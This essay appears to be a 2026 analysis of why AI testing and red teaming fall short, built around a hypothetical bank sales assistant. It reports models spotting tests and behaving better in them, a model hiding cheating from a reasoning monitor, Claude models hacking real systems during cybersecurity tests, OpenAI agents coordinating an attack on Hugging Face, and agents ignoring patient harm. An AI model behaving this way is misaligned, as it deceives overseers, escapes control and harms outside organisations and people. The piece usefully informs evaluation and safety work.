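Suppose the sales assistant wrongly closes 4 per cent of enquiries in real use, but recognises half of the tests and makes no errors in those. The testers will measure a failure rate of 2 per cent. If the supplier installs a new model that behaves no better in real use but recognises 95 per cent of the tests, the measured rate falls to 0.2 per cent. The new model looks ten times as reliable only because it is better at spotting tests. Running more tests wouldn't help, since a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate in tests, not in real use.

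Testers can also make matters worse by using the results carelessly. Vaid describes earlier research in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and detected cheating. When the developers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward and applied strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. A vendor that trains its assistant until it passes a given test could get a similar result.

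Records of actual use are more convincing than realistic tests. METR wrote in March that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. But this evidence is available only after release, and it covers only the failures that somebody notices.

### Agents that left their test environments

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is in a test. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January. In all four, the instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all the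 tests. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. In August, while gathering records for METR, the company came across more transcripts involving internet access. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found no other case as serious. Even a developer with complete records can miss an incident on its first search, and an outside tester with two weeks and a test account is much less likely to find one.

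In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames weak operational security and two faults in the models. The faults are motivated reasoning (reaching the conclusion that suits the task) and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. Anthropic also describes a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

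OpenAI had a more severe incident in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from an internal environment that OpenAI had thought secure. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had communicated and worked together beforehand. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that hundreds of agents took part, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe partly through luck.

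OWASP's lists have entries for most of what happened in these cases:

- **Rogue Agents** is the closest match, because the models went beyond what anyone had authorised. But OWASP's definition begins with malicious or compromised agents, and a model that keeps pursuing the task its testers set may be neither.
- **Tool Misuse** covers the harmful use of tools that the models had permission to use.
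- **Excessive Agency** covers the accidental internet connection in Anthropic's tests. It fits the UK case less well, since the institute had decided that the test needed the connection.
- **Insecure Inter-Agent Communication** sounds relevant to OpenAI's agents, but it concerns forged or altered messages. Agents that genuinely cooperate on something harmful don't need to forge anything.

Agent Goal Hijack doesn't seem to apply, because none of these accounts describes an outsider who redirected the models.

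Having a label for an incident doesn't mean having a test that would have caught it. Before Anthropic's tests began, someone could have spent a minute trying to load an outside web page from inside the environment, which would probably have exposed the faulty connection. That check wouldn't have shown that the models would attack real organisations once they had a connection, and it wouldn't have helped in the UK case, where the connection was intentional.

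### What evaluators with more access can examine

METR and the government AI institutes ask different questions from a commercial tester, and often have much better access.

| | Access | Time | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical commercial test | The product, test accounts and sometimes its code | One or two weeks | Can someone make this product do something forbidden? |
| METR before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 | The model with its reasoning visible, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | 10 business days | How much AI research could the model do? |
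| METR at four AI companies | The best internal models, their raw reasoning and non-public information | One month | Could agents inside the companies escape control? |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Offices, company equipment and internal tools | From October 2026 | How risky are Anthropic's models and practices? |
| Government AI institutes | Models, sometimes without their safeguards | Differs by test | Can attackers hijack a model or use it for serious harm? |

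METR (2026) had ten days with Mythos 5.1, no longer than many commercial tests take. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and its own knowledge of earlier models, supplemented by its own tests. In June, METR (2026) had run Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed evidence beyond these tests to reach that view.

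METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. These agents can have far more access than the models customers buy, and customers cannot commission tests of them. Even from a thorough test of its sales assistant, a bank would not learn whether the agents that helped build the assistant's model behaved well.

Greater access also brings restrictions. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic used a similar right in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could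 freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on that evidence. METR has the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether they affected its findings. A commercial tester's client, by contrast, can usually keep the entire report private.

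Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can check their reasoning and tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control and the claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. If Cotra is right, misaligned aims belong in the bottom row of the table even for evaluators with excellent access, who can investigate for longer but can't yet mark a requirement as met.

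### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would tamper with the systems or decisions of organisations using them as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic argues in the August report, among other things, that the models probably can't do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm.

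METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did this work before METR received employee-like access, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

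The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

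They still considered the risk low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. A misaligned model can cause a catastrophe only if it can also carry one out without being stopped. Roughly:

risk = chance of dangerous aims × chance of being able to act on them × chance that safeguards fail

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has dangerous aims, a 1 per cent chance that it could carry them out, and a 50 per cent chance that the safeguards fail. The combined risk is 1 in 2,000, which a reviewer can call low even without knowing whether the chance of dangerous aims is 5 or 20 per cent. If a later model with the same aims and safeguards has a 50 per cent chance of being able to carry out those aims, the risk rises to 1 in 40, and the reviewer's uncertainty about aims matters a great deal.

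The argument that a model poses little risk because its abilities are limited therefore has to be made again for each new model. METR had failed to find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities with its own tasks, and Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of a more capable model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

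A good commercial test result has the same weakness when nobody explains why the product passed. If the sales assistant leaked nothing because its model couldn't work out how to use the mail tool, the next model might leak a lot.

### The dispute over narrow red teaming

Critics of commercial testing think it examines the wrong thing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* distinguishes micro-level red teaming, which tests the model, from macro-level red teaming, which examines the whole system from proposal to retirement. At the start, a macro-level team would ask whether the job needs AI at all, who benefits, and what the system must never do. During design, it would ask how users might rely on the system too much. The team would also include people such as lawyers, policy staff and experts in the field where the company plans to use the system.

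A micro-level team testing the sales assistant tries to make the model obey a hostile email. A macro-level team might ask why the head of sales measures the assistant by how fast it clears enquiries. Changing this measure would remove the assistant's main reason to close enquiries unanswered, and no list of attacks would lead a tester to suggest the change.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025) make a more basic objection in *Security practices in AI development*. They compare testing a language model with testing ordinary software, where the number of possible paths through a program grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Thirty yes-or-no decisions in a row can produce more than a billion paths. Testers can try only a sample, so any claim about the rest is a prediction based on assumptions about where the errors are. That prediction is less reliable for a model that behaves well in tests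 and differently afterwards. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that red teaming has made companies' safety claims more acceptable to the public but cannot guarantee them.

The experiments with groups of agents strengthen the critics' case. Vaid's agents and Srinivasan's teams ran on unmodified models, and in both studies the same model behaved much better alone than in a group, so testing the model alone could not have revealed the difference.

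Practitioners can fairly reply that most companies don't run networks of 256 agents, and many haven't fixed much simpler problems. The flaw in Microsoft's video product came from an outdated software library. The testers who entered Anthropic's systems in October got in through other companies' software, a breach that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, calls the scariest of the recent hacks. A vendor with a limited budget will usually prevent more harm this year by updating its software, removing unused permissions and checking its logins than by studying its model's aims.

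The available counts only partly support this, because failures without an attacker already make up a large minority of the harmful cases in Kumar and colleagues' incident registry.

The practitioners' best argument is that tight permissions work whatever the cause of the failure. If ordinary code holds every message to an outside address, the sales assistant can't send the mailbox's contents out, whether a stranger has fooled it, it has misread a request, or it has acquired a strange aim of its own. A working block on internet access would likewise have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, whatever the models' motives. This is a strong reason to fix permissions first, especially while nobody has a reliable test for misaligned aims.

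The argument is weaker when the task itself needs broad permissions. An agent that repairs live servers must be able to change them. Anthropic's staff use their newest model to write software and generate training data, and the company can't remove those powers without giving up the work. It can still keep logs, make changes easy to undo and require approval for the riskiest ones, though each approval takes time and attention.

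Restricting permissions also does little to prevent harm done entirely through permitted actions. Vaid's agents could only list, read and write files, run the visible tests and submit their work. They needed all of these permissions to do the job honestly, so none could be removed. The same problem applies to the sales assistant that wrongly closed enquiries.

Very capable agents may also find flaws in the software that enforces their permissions, because the best models are now good at finding such flaws. OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside an internal environment, but they attacked another company from it. A company should therefore have someone attack these controls as well as the model, ideally with an agent at least as capable as the one they must contain.

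In the sepsis experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents with narrow assignments tended to stay within them even when they saw that patients would be harmed. Giving one agent authority over the whole system was among the most effective remedies. A company that gives every agent the smallest possible role may limit the damage each one can do but also make it less likely that any of them will deal with a shared problem.

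One compromise would be a safety agent that can read everything and halt the project but can't change anything, which would give it much less power to do damage. It is unknown whether this would work as well, since the safety lead in the experiment could edit any file.

For harm that permissions can't prevent, companies can check results after launch, for example by asking customers each week about 20 random "resolved" enquiries, as suggested earlier. If the assistant wrongly closes 5 per cent of enquiries, the chance of finding at least one case is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, in the first week and about 98 per cent after four weeks. The assistant can't behave differently for this check, because the enquiries are real and the vendor chooses them only after the assistant has closed them. The check would also work whether the cause was a hostile email, a cheat copied from another assistant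 or a misaligned aim. However, the vendor has to think of asking customers, and the assistant would wrongly close about 1,000 of every 20,000 enquiries it handled before the problem was found.
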